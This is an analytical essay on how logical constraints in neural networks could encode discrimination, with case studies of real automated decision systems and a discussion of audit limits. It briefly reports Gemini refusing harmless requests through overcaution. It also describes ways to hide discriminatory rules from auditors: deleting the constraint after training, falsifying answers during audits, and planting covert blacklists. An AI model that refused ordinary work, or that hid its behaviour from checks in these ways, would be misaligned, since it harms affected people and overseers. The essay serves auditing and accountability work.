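### Asking a bias program for the biased decision

A bank that has a logic program describing bias could discriminate without any further training. The program by Adriaensen and colleagues contains both the fair answer, CanRepay, and the biased one, GetsLoan, and a user can query either. The applicant from a poor neighbourhood has a 0.9 probability of CanRepay but only a 0.71 probability of GetsLoan. A bank with a cut-off of 0.8 would approve the applicant based on CanRepay and refuse them based on GetsLoan.

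If the bank kept the rule about prejudice after training, anyone could also change the rule's chance of prejudice from 0.21 to 1. This would reduce the probability of a loan to zero for everyone in the neighbourhood without changing the network.

The presence of bias rules wouldn't prove misuse, because a bank that uses them to correct biased features also has to keep them in the working system.

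### What the developers acknowledge

Several developers of these methods have warned about misuse. Seo and colleagues' DeepCTRL method lets a user set a rule's strength after training, and they write that it could have undesired outcomes "if used with bad intentions to teach unethical biases". They include blacklists among the kinds of knowledge that count as rules.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck trained GPT-2 to avoid a list of toxic words. They warn that the same approach can steer a model "towards toxic and harmful generations". Their measure of toxicity includes attacks on people's identity, so the warning covers some discriminatory text as well as swearing.

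He, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a third warning in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*. They trained a classifier to infer people's professions from short biographies while relying as little as possible on words that reveal gender. They trained another model to find those words, then penalised the classifier for using them. The score for predicting gender from the words the classifier used fell from 0.98 to 0.38, while accuracy on professions fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. They point out that a malicious user could optimise the constraint "in a reversed way" and keep the most biased parts of a text. Their constraint is a numerical penalty rather than a logical formula, but it has the same weakness, because the correction depends on a tool that detects gender. They recommend audits by everyone with a stake in the system and want deployers to show users which words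 a prediction relied on.

Chamon and Ribeiro write that models trained under constraints are "not necessarily safe or fair", and that the policies behind the constraints can be important sources of bias. Such bias can arise without bad intentions. For example, a cautious lender might refuse loans to anyone who worked fewer than 600 days in the past three years. The lender may only want borrowers with stable incomes, but the rule would exclude many women who took maternity leave.

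In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) used information about which classes are related in meaning to make an image classifier's mistakes less serious. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist, for example, is less serious than mistaking one for a fallen branch. They suggest that human knowledge could give models fairer associations than the data contain, but caution developers against embedding biased ones.

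A model can also learn a discriminatory rule that no person wrote. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) presents a method that learns readable rules from data, and reports that some rules it learned from an outdated dataset reflect that dataset's biases. The paper warns that such rules would be dangerous if they became policy, and says that domain experts should audit every rule, whether or not it looks discriminatory.

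These warnings are brief, and the papers' experiments do not test deliberately discriminatory rules. The argument that such rules would work relies on the mathematics and on neutral examples such as the zebra.

### Limiting what the rules can express

No method accepts every possible formula, but the existing limits tend to exclude fair rules and allow discriminatory ones, the opposite of what a developer might hope for. Ahmed and colleagues say that their method handles only strict rules, not requirements that hold on average. With a suitable list of names, an engineer could therefore forbid a language model to mention anyone from group B when it recommends job candidates, but could not require it to recommend both groups equally often.

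*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) finds that large networks can overfit to fairness rules, which can make the rules harder to enforce on new cases. This weakens the claim that training can enforce any formula, but it probably gives little protection against a rule such as "approve no one in B". A network can follow that rule by reading one input, whereas equalized odds requires error rates to stay equal across groups when the network is used on new people.

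A stricter proposal would ban formulas that name a protected attribute. The bank could then no longer write a parity rule, but it could still write a discriminatory rule that uses a proxy. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants from B live in one district, along with 10 of the 100 from A. A rule against lending in that district excludes 80% of B and 10% of A without naming either group.

Removing the attribute from the data as well doesn't solve the problem, because the model can still use proxies. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) suggests checking for proxy use by training a second model to recover the protected attributes from the first model's internal numbers, but a ban on recording the attributes would prevent that check.

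A user may also be able to recreate the missing attribute. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez say their linear probes have the advantage of "not being bound to pre-existing data or features". If a network's internal numbers contain enough information about membership in group B, someone with examples of people inside and outside the group could build a predicate for it, even though the training data have no column for membership.

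The developer could extend the ban to proxies, but income, occupation and address all carry some information about groups, and a lender needs at least some of them. Individual fairness is defined without reference to groups, but its similarity measure can include a proxy such as postcode.

### Swapping the groups

Another possible safeguard is to swap A and B in a rule and see whether its meaning changes. "Approve A and B at the same rate" means the same after the swap. "Approve no one in B" becomes "approve no one in A", which is a different rule. A program could run this test and reject any rule whose meaning changes.

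The test would catch crude discrimination, but it would also reject some corrective rules and let some discriminatory ones through.

| Rule | Does the swap change it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approve A and B at the same rate | no | corrective if the original gap was unjustified |
| Approve no one in B | yes | discriminatory |
| Never score B below A for the same record | yes | corrective if B faces unjustified disadvantage |
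| Approve no one from one district | no | discriminatory if the district is a proxy for B and the exclusion is unjustified |

Wang and Gupta describe their constraints as suitable where a model should "favor the less fortunate", which requires a corrective rule that treats the two sides differently and so would fail the test. The rule that Heilmann and colleagues' program generated for the reoffending data would also fail, because it stopped age from changing predictions for Black defendants but not for others. The minimum rate constraint that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose would pass, because it sets the same minimum for both groups.

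A test that examines only the formula, however elaborate, cannot tell whether a constraint corrects discrimination or encodes it. For example, a rule might require that members of group B never score below members of group A with the same record. This rule corrects unfair treatment in a town where lenders have long treated B unfairly, but it protects B's advantage in a town where lenders have always favoured B. The formula and the training steps are identical in both towns, so the test must give the same result. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who the groups are, how lenders have treated them and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

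The swap is still useful for deciding which rules need an explanation. If a bank's rule treats A and B differently, the bank should be able to say why. But the bank may also need to justify a rule that passes the swap test, such as a refusal to lend in a particular district.

### When the records agree with the rule

Training doesn't check whether a rule is fair, but the training data can make some rules harder to learn than others. A rule that contradicts the recorded decisions raises the ordinary loss, so the model has to give up some accuracy on those records to satisfy it. This obstructs discrimination only if the records contradict the discriminatory rule.

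In the running example, the bank approved 60 people from A and 40 from B. A model that approves no one in B contradicts at least 40 of those decisions, while one that satisfies parity can contradict as few as 20, so the discriminatory rule fits these records less well than parity does. If a prejudiced bank had instead approved 60 people from A and only five from B, refusing everyone in B would contradict as few as five decisions, while parity would contradict at least 55. The more the records reflect prejudice against B, the less accuracy the model appears to lose by following the discriminatory rule.

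In experiments with shop sales, Seo and colleagues trained a model with the rule that a higher price means lower sales, using goods for which this was generally true. The best setting for the rule's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.45. It was 0.3 for goods where the relationship was weaker, and 0 for goods whose sales tended to rise with price. A user could therefore discover that the rule didn't suit those goods by checking the best setting, but the same check on the prejudiced bank's records could favour a rule against group B.

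Chamon and Ribeiro's multipliers, which training raises while a model is violating a constraint, give similar information about individuals. On the Adult income data, an ordinary network would have changed its prediction for about 8% of people if their recorded gender had been reversed. With a constraint for each person, the prediction stayed the same for more than 99%. The people with the largest multipliers, for whom the constraint was hardest to satisfy, were more often non-white, married or born outside the United States. Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that training also had to overcome other prejudices related to sexism. A large multiplier can therefore help an engineer find prejudice in the data, but a badly chosen constraint could also produce one.

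Some knowledge may be hard to teach a network because it has no basis in the data. Abreu and colleagues cite Bertinetto and colleagues (2020), who found that arbitrary groupings of image classes made a classifier's mistakes much more serious than sensible groupings did. This is another reason to doubt that training can enforce every rule equally well. But if the data contain the protected attribute or a strong proxy for it, a discriminatory rule is not arbitrary in this sense, because the model has a clear pattern to learn.

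### How much does logic add to the risk?

One objection is that a bank doesn't need neurosymbolic methods to discriminate. A programmer can write "if the applicant is in group B, refuse" in one line of ordinary code, which is easier and more reliable than training a network to do it. A bank can also discriminate without writing any rule, by training a model on prejudiced decisions. And an attacker can make a model unfair through its training data. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, found that a small proportion of deliberately misleading training cases can greatly increase unfairness without a large loss of accuracy.

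Ahmed and colleagues' results give some support to this objection. They measured how often GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text when it continued a prompt 25 times. The original model did so for 34.1% of prompts. Further training on the less toxic half of its own output, with no logical rule, reduced this to 14.1%, and adding the rule reduced it to 9.8%. The choice of training data therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the improvement. If steering a model towards harmful text works in a similar way, someone could achieve most of the effect without a logical rule, although the experiment didn't test this.

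The objection is convincing about a bank's ability to discriminate, but less convincing about its ability to hide that it does. A reviewer can see a line of code that refuses group B, or a hard constraint that forms a separate layer of the model. A soft constraint affects only the training, and the bank can delete the formula afterwards. The finished network then contains only weights, and no single weight need correspond to the rule. Biased training data are equally hard to see in a finished network, so hiding a rule this way is a new danger compared with ordinary code, but not compared with biased data.

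DeepCTRL's adjustable strength makes concealment easier in another way, because a user can switch a rule on only for certain applicants. Ordinary code can have a switch too, but readers can see the condition it controls. In DeepCTRL, the working code may show only a number for the strength, while what the rule does depends on the weights. The strength can also be set outside the range used in training. In a test on predicting heart disease, Seo and colleagues raised it above 1, and the predictions continued to improve up to 1.4.

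Setting the strength to zero doesn't necessarily restore the model the bank would have had without the rule. Seo and colleagues say that zero minimises the rule's contribution, but part of the network learned from the rule and the data together. They found that predictions at zero could be better than those of a network trained on the data alone, so the rule had a lasting effect. That effect was helpful in their case, but a discriminatory rule might have a harmful one.

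Discrimination is also easier to notice in a written rule than in a model learned from prejudiced records. A manager can read "approve no one from this district" in a few seconds and ask for a reason, but might never notice the same pattern in 50,000 past decisions. The bank gets this benefit only if it keeps the formula and shows reviewers the version it used, because a network trained with a soft constraint runs just as well without the formula after training.

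## What happened when organisations wrote rules into deployed systems

In the documented cases, organisations mostly put rules around a model rather than training them into it. They put the rules in software that handles applications, instructions to a model, filters on training data or blocks on output. Some systems had no learned model, but the cases still show what kinds of rules people write, what those rules do and how outsiders discover them.

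### Rejecting job applicants by age and sex

iTutorGroup, which taught English online to students in China, hired tutors living in the United States. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2023), alleged that the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. As a formula, the rule is

∀x ( ( Woman(x) ∧ Age(x) ≥ 55 ) ∨ ( Man(x) ∧ Age(x) ≥ 60 ) → Reject(x) )

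It uses two protected attributes, so the software would reject a woman of 57 but not a man of the same age.

One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the software rejected her immediately when she gave her real birth date. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. Her two applications differed only in age but got different decisions, and the verification programs described earlier search for such pairs.

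The EEOC said iTutorGroup had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The company denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay them $365,000, or less than $1,825 each on average. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it must interview the people it rejected, and it may not ask applicants for their birth dates. Without birth dates the software could not apply the same age rule, although a graduation year would be a close substitute.

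*EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2023) called this the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring. But the EEOC's announcement does not mention AI, and the rule it describes is an ordinary programmed cut-off. The case therefore supports the objection that an employer can discriminate without machine learning.

### A lender with a written rule and a learned proxy

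The student loan company Earnest Operations used both written rules and a learned model. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), the company's lending process had three stages and included "knockout rules", which reject an applicant outright. The law firm Paul Hastings says one of these rules automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence.

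The learned model used a feature called the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate of loans linked to a particular college. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because other people from their colleges had repaid their loans at different rates. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

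Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the company would stop using both the immigration rule and the default rate. Anyone who read the immigration rule could see whom it excluded, but finding the effect of the default rate required comparing results across racial groups.

### The nationality list in UK visa processing

In 2015 the UK Home Office introduced the Streaming Tool, which rated each visit visa application red, amber or green. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the department kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and the tool automatically rated applicants with those nationalities red. A caseworker then had to examine the application more closely and justify any approval to a more senior officer.

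Caseworkers approved about 99.5% of applications rated green and 48.59% of those rated red. The gap does not measure the effect of the list, because other factors could also produce a red rating and some red applications were probably weaker.

Being on the list could also keep a nationality there. A nationality could be added if it had many "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as visitors overstaying. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally strong applications, but only one is on the list, and closer scrutiny raises its refusals from 50 to 100. It then has twice as many refusals as the other country, which is a reason to keep it on the list.

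The details came out through a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a technology campaign group. In a letter to Foxglove, the Home Office disclosed that the tool used nationality, but it never revealed each factor's weight. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that some universities and charities had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to the UK. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and withdrew it in August 2020, before a court heard the case.

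Its first replacement did not use nationality. Staff checked four conditions, such as whether the trip would cost more than 10% of the applicant's annual income. But the list of nationalities returned in October 2021, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* by David Neal (2023), the official borders inspector. A minister had authorised closer examination of applicants from the listed countries. Neal's inspectors found 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to more experienced staff for a decision.

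These profiles combined nationality with other facts, but some were still broad. One covered everyone of one nationality who applied for a six-month visa at one application centre. The Home Office justified it by noting that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The inspectors expected a narrower profile. They also found that caseworkers generally decided applications on their merits, though flagged applications took longer.

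The Home Office still uses some refusals to decide which nationalities go on the list, so the new system has not fully removed the feedback problem. In *Visas* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Seema Malhotra said that neither the old tool nor the new one used AI. *Complexity application routing solution* (Home Office, 2025) describes a version for refugee family reunion that the department introduced in April 2025.

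More recently, the UK has put some nationality rules into published law. Since March 2026, the Home Office has refused Skilled Worker visas to Afghan applicants and student visas to applicants from several countries, including Afghanistan, Cameroon and Myanmar (Lenihan and Christen, 2026, *How the March 2026 Statement of Changes affects people and companies*). These rules affect applicants more directly than a red rating does, but applicants can read them.

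### Nationality inside a Dutch risk model

The learned model in the Dutch childcare benefit system included a protected attribute, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, among its several dozen indicators. The tax authority's benefits office used the model to choose which applications staff should check by hand. Engineers trained it on correct and incorrect applications, and it combined the indicators into a risk score from 0 to 1.

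*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes its investigation of the model. The office's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, but that nobody could get a high score for that reason alone. Officials had chosen to include nationality, and training determined how much it counted. They had not written a rule to check foreigners first.

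Documents show that the tax authority used the nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, although the authority says use began in 2013. It removed the indicator after retraining the model because nationality no longer helped to predict which applications were wrong, not because of concern about discrimination.

A high score could delay a family's payment while staff asked for evidence, and the staff could not see which indicators had caused the score. Until the end of 2019 the office also applied the benefit rules strictly, so staff could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand repayment if a document was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

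The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament, reports that staff checked the childcare or housing benefits of about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019. People who were single, had low incomes or were not Dutch were overrepresented. The letter also identifies one of the model's indicators, the age of a person's citizen service number, as a proxy for nationality. The office had included it to work out how long the person had been in the Netherlands. Deleting the nationality indicator would have left this proxy in the model.

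The investigation began with a tip in April 2017 that the office kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities and might be using nationality to select people for checks. That July the tax authority told the regulator that it did not select people for extra checks by nationality. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been incomplete. The regulator then obtained the model's *scorecards*, which list the indicators and their values, and confirmed from them that the model used Dutch nationality but not second nationalities.

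The regulator also found a 2013 request for monthly counts of applicants by nationality, intended to reveal organised fraud. An employee had deleted the searches, so the regulator could not establish how often anyone had run them or what staff did with most of the results.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the model's use of nationality and for other misuse of nationality data. The office had stopped using the model for good in July 2020. According to Amnesty International (2021), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and parents, journalists and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about how the model worked. The wider scandal, which led the Dutch government to resign, also involved separate fraud investigations, so the number of false accusations does not measure the harm the model did.

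### Asking ChatGPT which grants to cancel

In a more recent case, the rule was written in ordinary English. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency that funds research and culture, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to help choose them. For each grant they asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]?" (Fortune, 2026). ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters.

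In outline, the rule was

∀x ( RelatesToDEI(x) → Cancel(x) )

The officials wrote the rule but left the meaning of its main predicate to ChatGPT. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes the court's finding that one of them did not define "DEI" for ChatGPT and had no idea how it understood the term. Nobody could therefore know which grants the rule covered without asking ChatGPT about each one, whereas a reader can work out who will be rejected under a rule such as iTutorGroup's.

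The prompts became public because scholarly organisations and an authors' group sued and presented a spreadsheet of them as evidence. On May 7, 2026, a federal judge ordered the agency to reinstate the grants, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the judge found violations of free speech and equal protection. It was not clear at the time whether the government would appeal.

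Although this rule selected projects by subject rather than people by group, the organisations that sued argued that cancelling grants because they were connected to DEI still discriminated by race, ethnicity and gender.

### Google's block on a label

Google wrote a rule to stop an offensive mistake. In 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the new Google Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label for any photograph:

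∀x ¬Label(x, gorilla)

More than two years later, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) found that Google had removed gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported that the block was still in place after eight years.

This hard constraint on the output stops the app from repeating the insult, but it also stops the app from labelling photographs of gorillas. That is a minor loss compared with the serious harm it prevents, so the block made sense as an emergency measure.

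The block does not correct the classifier. Someone using the app cannot tell whether the model still confuses Black people with gorillas, because the output would be the same either way. If engineers used the model in another product without the block, the mistake could return. The app could also still give a person some other degrading label.

### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini, its AI chatbot. Google wanted requests such as "football players" to produce people of more than one ethnicity. But the system also varied the ethnicity of people in historical pictures, and users shared its images of Black Nazis. Within three weeks of the launch, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

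In Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gives two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan adds that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group.

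The first fault resembles a formula with a missing condition. The intended rule was something like

∀r ( AsksForPeople(r) ∧ ¬SpecifiesGroup(r) ∧ ¬HistoricalSetting(r) → VariedPeople(r) )

where r is a request. Without the two middle conditions, the rule applies to a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" as well as to one for "a veterinarian with a dog". Adding the conditions does not fully solve the problem, because another model must then recognise a historical setting, and some requests are ambiguous.

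It is unclear where this rule acted. Raghavan writes that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean further training or a change to its instructions. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* points to the instructions. Gemini rewrote each request and passed it to a separate image model, Imagen 2, and the problems seemed to come from the rewriting. If so, Google could change the rule without retraining the image model.

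### A word list that removed minority dialects

A rule can disadvantage groups even if it does not mention them and its author wants to reduce offence. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a large collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train language models, including Google's T5. Its creators removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words:

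∀x ( ContainsListedWord(x) → Remove(x) )

People originally compiled the list to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. That is a much narrower task than judging a whole web page, which may be a medical article or a court report that contains one listed word.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared versions of the collection with and without this filter. They used a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled.

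| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the finished collection |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed pages in African American English at almost seven times the rate for pages in White-aligned English. These rates apply only to the language of the pages, because the researchers did not try to identify who wrote them. The model that classified the pages was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some longer texts.

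The word list explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4. If it removed 42% of the pages in that dialect and the rest make up 0.07% of the finished collection, such pages made up only about 0.11% before the filter. Dropping the list would have kept many of them, but the collection would still have been overwhelmingly in White-aligned English.

The filter also removed some writing about minorities. Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues tested, those for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. They read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and classed 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents as non-offensive or non-sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. In their wider sample of removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered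 science, medicine, law and politics.

Dodge and colleagues warn that models trained on such data will work worse on text by and about these groups, though they did not train models with and without the filter to measure the difference. They recommend against filtering web data with word lists.

Their rates apply to one list and one collection of pages from 2019, so they do not show how much minority writing developers removed from the training data of models released in 2025 and 2026. A newer filter that judges whole passages could avoid some of these mistakes, but it could make similar ones if it learned from people who rate African American English as more offensive.

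### How close the cases come to a trained rule

None of these cases documents an organisation training a discriminatory formula into a model. The Dutch model is the closest, because it contained a group feature whose weight it learned in training. But it learned that weight from past applications, not from a formula about how to treat people who were not Dutch. Gemini may be an example of training with a corrective aim, if "tuned" means that Google changed the model's weights.

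The cases show that organisations are willing to use protected attributes in automated decisions, which is one part of the risk. They provide no evidence that anyone has done so with the dual-use methods described earlier, or of how well those methods would work in a real lending or hiring system.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has used a logical constraint to make a model discriminate. iTutorGroup's rule was easy to expose because changing an applicant's birth date reversed the decision. A soft constraint might lower older applicants' scores only slightly, so the same change would reverse few decisions. The evidence in the British and Dutch cases came from letters, scorecards and officials' statements, and a company that deletes its training formula may leave less evidence behind.

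A trained constraint could also last longer than the Dutch nationality indicator, which the tax authority dropped when it stopped helping the model predict errors. A penalty for breaking a discriminatory rule does not depend on whether the rule helps prediction, so retraining with the same penalty would keep pushing the model towards discrimination even after the data stopped supporting the rule.

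## Whether an auditor can detect a discriminatory rule

An auditor with access to the bank's files can read a logical constraint before training and ask the bank to justify it. After training, a soft constraint is present only in the network's weights and is difficult to recover from them. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* describes a 1994 method that wrote experts' knowledge into a network before training. Nobody could extract that knowledge afterwards, because training had spread it across many weights.

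An auditor who arrives after training must therefore judge the model mostly by its behaviour. The verification programs described earlier need the weights, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

### What outside tests can show

An outside auditor can submit pairs of applications to the model that differ only in a protected attribute, compare approval rates between groups, or submit inputs chosen to test for a suspected rule.

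Suppose a bank's rule lowers the score of everyone in group B by 0.03. This changes the decision only for people who would otherwise score just above the cut-off, say 4% of group B. If the auditor sees only decisions, they have a 44% chance of finding no difference in 20 pairs, and a 2% chance in 100 pairs. If the bank also reveals scores, the auditor can see the difference in a single pair.

Testing pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute will not expose a model that discriminates only through proxies, such as address. An auditor could change the address instead, but would first have to suspect a particular district.

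*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures how much proxies shift each person's score. On the Adult income data, proxies for sex raised men's scores by an average of 7.5 points and lowered women's by 8.0. Men also received favourable predictions more often than women, by 17 percentage points. The model was a standard classifier trained on real data, with no planted rule, so a test like this can find discrimination without showing whether a written rule or prejudiced records caused it.

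An auditor can easily miss a rule about a rare combination of attributes. If a rule affects only divorced women over 55 in one district, and they make up one in 5,000 applicants, a random sample of 2,000 applicants has a 67% chance of including none of them.

Comparing approval rates also requires knowing who belongs to each group. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to report how many people they left out because their group was unknown. An auditor can't tell from this count how the tool treats those people.

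An auditor also needs to know what the real applicants are like. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an outsider without this information gets a biased estimate of a model's fairness. If a bank penalises group B only when applicants have weak records, and the auditor's test applicants mostly have strong ones, the auditor will underestimate the gap between groups.

### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose a bank approves 45% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of its applicants, and 50% of everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include about 20 people from the subgroup. The bank would approve about nine of them, compared with ten under equal treatment, and a difference of one approval could easily be due to chance.

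The uncertainty in the gap between two approval rates, called its standard error, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people sampled. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in about 5% of audits of a fair model.

| Applicants sampled at random | People from the subgroup | Smallest significant gap | Chance of detecting the 5-point gap |
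|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 22 points | 7% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 10 points | 17% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 7 points | 29% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 5 points | 51% |
| 40,000 | 800 | 3.5 points | 80% |

An auditor who can choose whom to sample needs far fewer people. Sampling about 1,560 people from the subgroup and 1,560 others also gives an 80% chance of detection. But the auditor must know who is in the subgroup, and a bank with 50,000 applicants a year has only 1,000 from it.

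Paired tests need even fewer cases when they work. If the model uses the recorded attribute and this changes the decision for 5% of the subgroup, 59 pairs of cases that differ only in that attribute have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. The auditor needs thousands of real decisions mainly when the model discriminates through proxies.

Even the most extreme result is unconvincing when a subgroup is very small. If a bank refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse all four members of a subgroup one time in 16 by chance, which is too often to count as statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risk of disease, 12 of the 15 characteristics tested had too few patients to reliably detect a gap as large as the one observed. The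 largest gaps were between combinations of characteristics, such as race and type of insurance. Some of these combinations had only 30 to 45 patients, so the researchers did not claim the gaps as findings.

New York lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to DCWP. This avoids publishing unreliable figures, but a rule against a subgroup of 1.9% may never show up in an audit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such a subgroup as unresolved. If someone suspects harm, the auditor should look at other evidence, including the features the model uses, how it reaches decisions and what the organisation has documented. This evidence includes the constraint file, where a single line could show that a discriminatory rule exists even if 40,000 decisions might not be enough to detect it.

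### Models that look fairer than they are

These calculations assume that the bank's model treats the auditor's test cases like real applicants. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that companies usually know when a regulator is testing them. They prove that a company can make an unfair model look fair by falsifying a few answers, and that this is easier when one group in the audit is small. They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then removed the ones those searches would find.

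An explanation can also make an unfair model seem fairer than it is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such an explanation can fit the model's later decisions as well, and concluded that detection will be difficult in practice. An auditor can estimate the risk by measuring how much fairness varies among explanations that closely match the model's decisions. If it varies widely, an explanation that makes the model look fair is weak evidence that the model is fair.

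As a remedy, Godinot and colleagues propose having the company answer a large set of questions without knowing which ones the auditor will use. To be confident of passing, the company would have to falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. Suppose the auditor already knows the model's true answers to 50 of the questions, and the company can't tell which 50. If the company falsifies 2% of its answers, the auditor has a 64% chance of noticing at least one false answer. If it falsifies 10%, the chance is over 99%. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) similarly suggests comparing a company's answers with what the auditor already knows about which answers are likely.

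Even an honest audit may not describe the model that the company uses afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap could grow if a company changed its model but kept every decision that the auditor had checked. In the running example, the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from A and 40 of 100 from B. Refusing any of the 40 approved in B, or approving any of the 40 refused in A, would widen the gap by one percentage point. If the auditor has checked 50 of these 80 people, the gap could still grow by 30 points. It could grow less after a larger audit, but no audit covers the applicants who arrive after it.

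The most pessimistic result is a 2022 proof that, in some cases, a test would have to break standard encryption to detect behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes this proof and gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is right 90% of the time, but it also flags everyone on a secret blacklist.

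This proof is less worrying for rules against large groups than for rules against a few chosen people. If a bank's model refuses most of group B, an auditor will see it in the approval rates, however well someone has hidden the rule. But an audit that finds no discrimination cannot rule out a short blacklist of specific people.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that it is sometimes possible to remove hidden behaviour without finding it. A program queries the model on many randomly chosen cases and calculates a person's answer from the results, instead of querying the model on that person directly. A hidden rule aimed at that person then has little influence. The proof requires the true answers to closely follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as rising in proportion to each feature, and loan repayment may not follow one.

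### Publishing the rules

If a bank published its constraint file, a program could run the group-swap test on every formula, but people would still have to recognise the proxies. They would also have to trust that the file is complete and that the bank used it.

Publishing a model's learned rules avoids this second problem if the rules are themselves the model. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* recommends releasing the rules publicly so that the people subject to them can audit them. Some of the biased rules that its model learned from the Adult data used gender or country of origin, which a reader could see directly.

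However, a learned set of rules can be too long to check easily. For tic-tac-toe, the method learned the eight ways to win, with three conditions each. For the Adult dataset, it learned an average of 69 rules with more than 22 conditions each, or over 1,500 conditions in total. It also predicted less well there, with an F1 score of 0.65 compared with 0.70 for XGBoost, a popular method that doesn't produce a short list of rules. A bank using such rules would have to give up some accuracy, and an auditor could still overlook a discriminatory combination among the 69 rules.

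### Signed records of training

A signed record can help show which rules went into a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes records that list the data, training scripts, configuration and settings such as the learning rate. A digital signature ties the record to the exact model file, so a company cannot attach it to a different model. If a bank's constraints were in the configuration, replacing them later would create a mismatch with the signed record.

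Some of these entries are *hashes*, short codes calculated from a file. An auditor can use a hash to check that a file is the original, but not to recover a constraint file that the bank has deleted.

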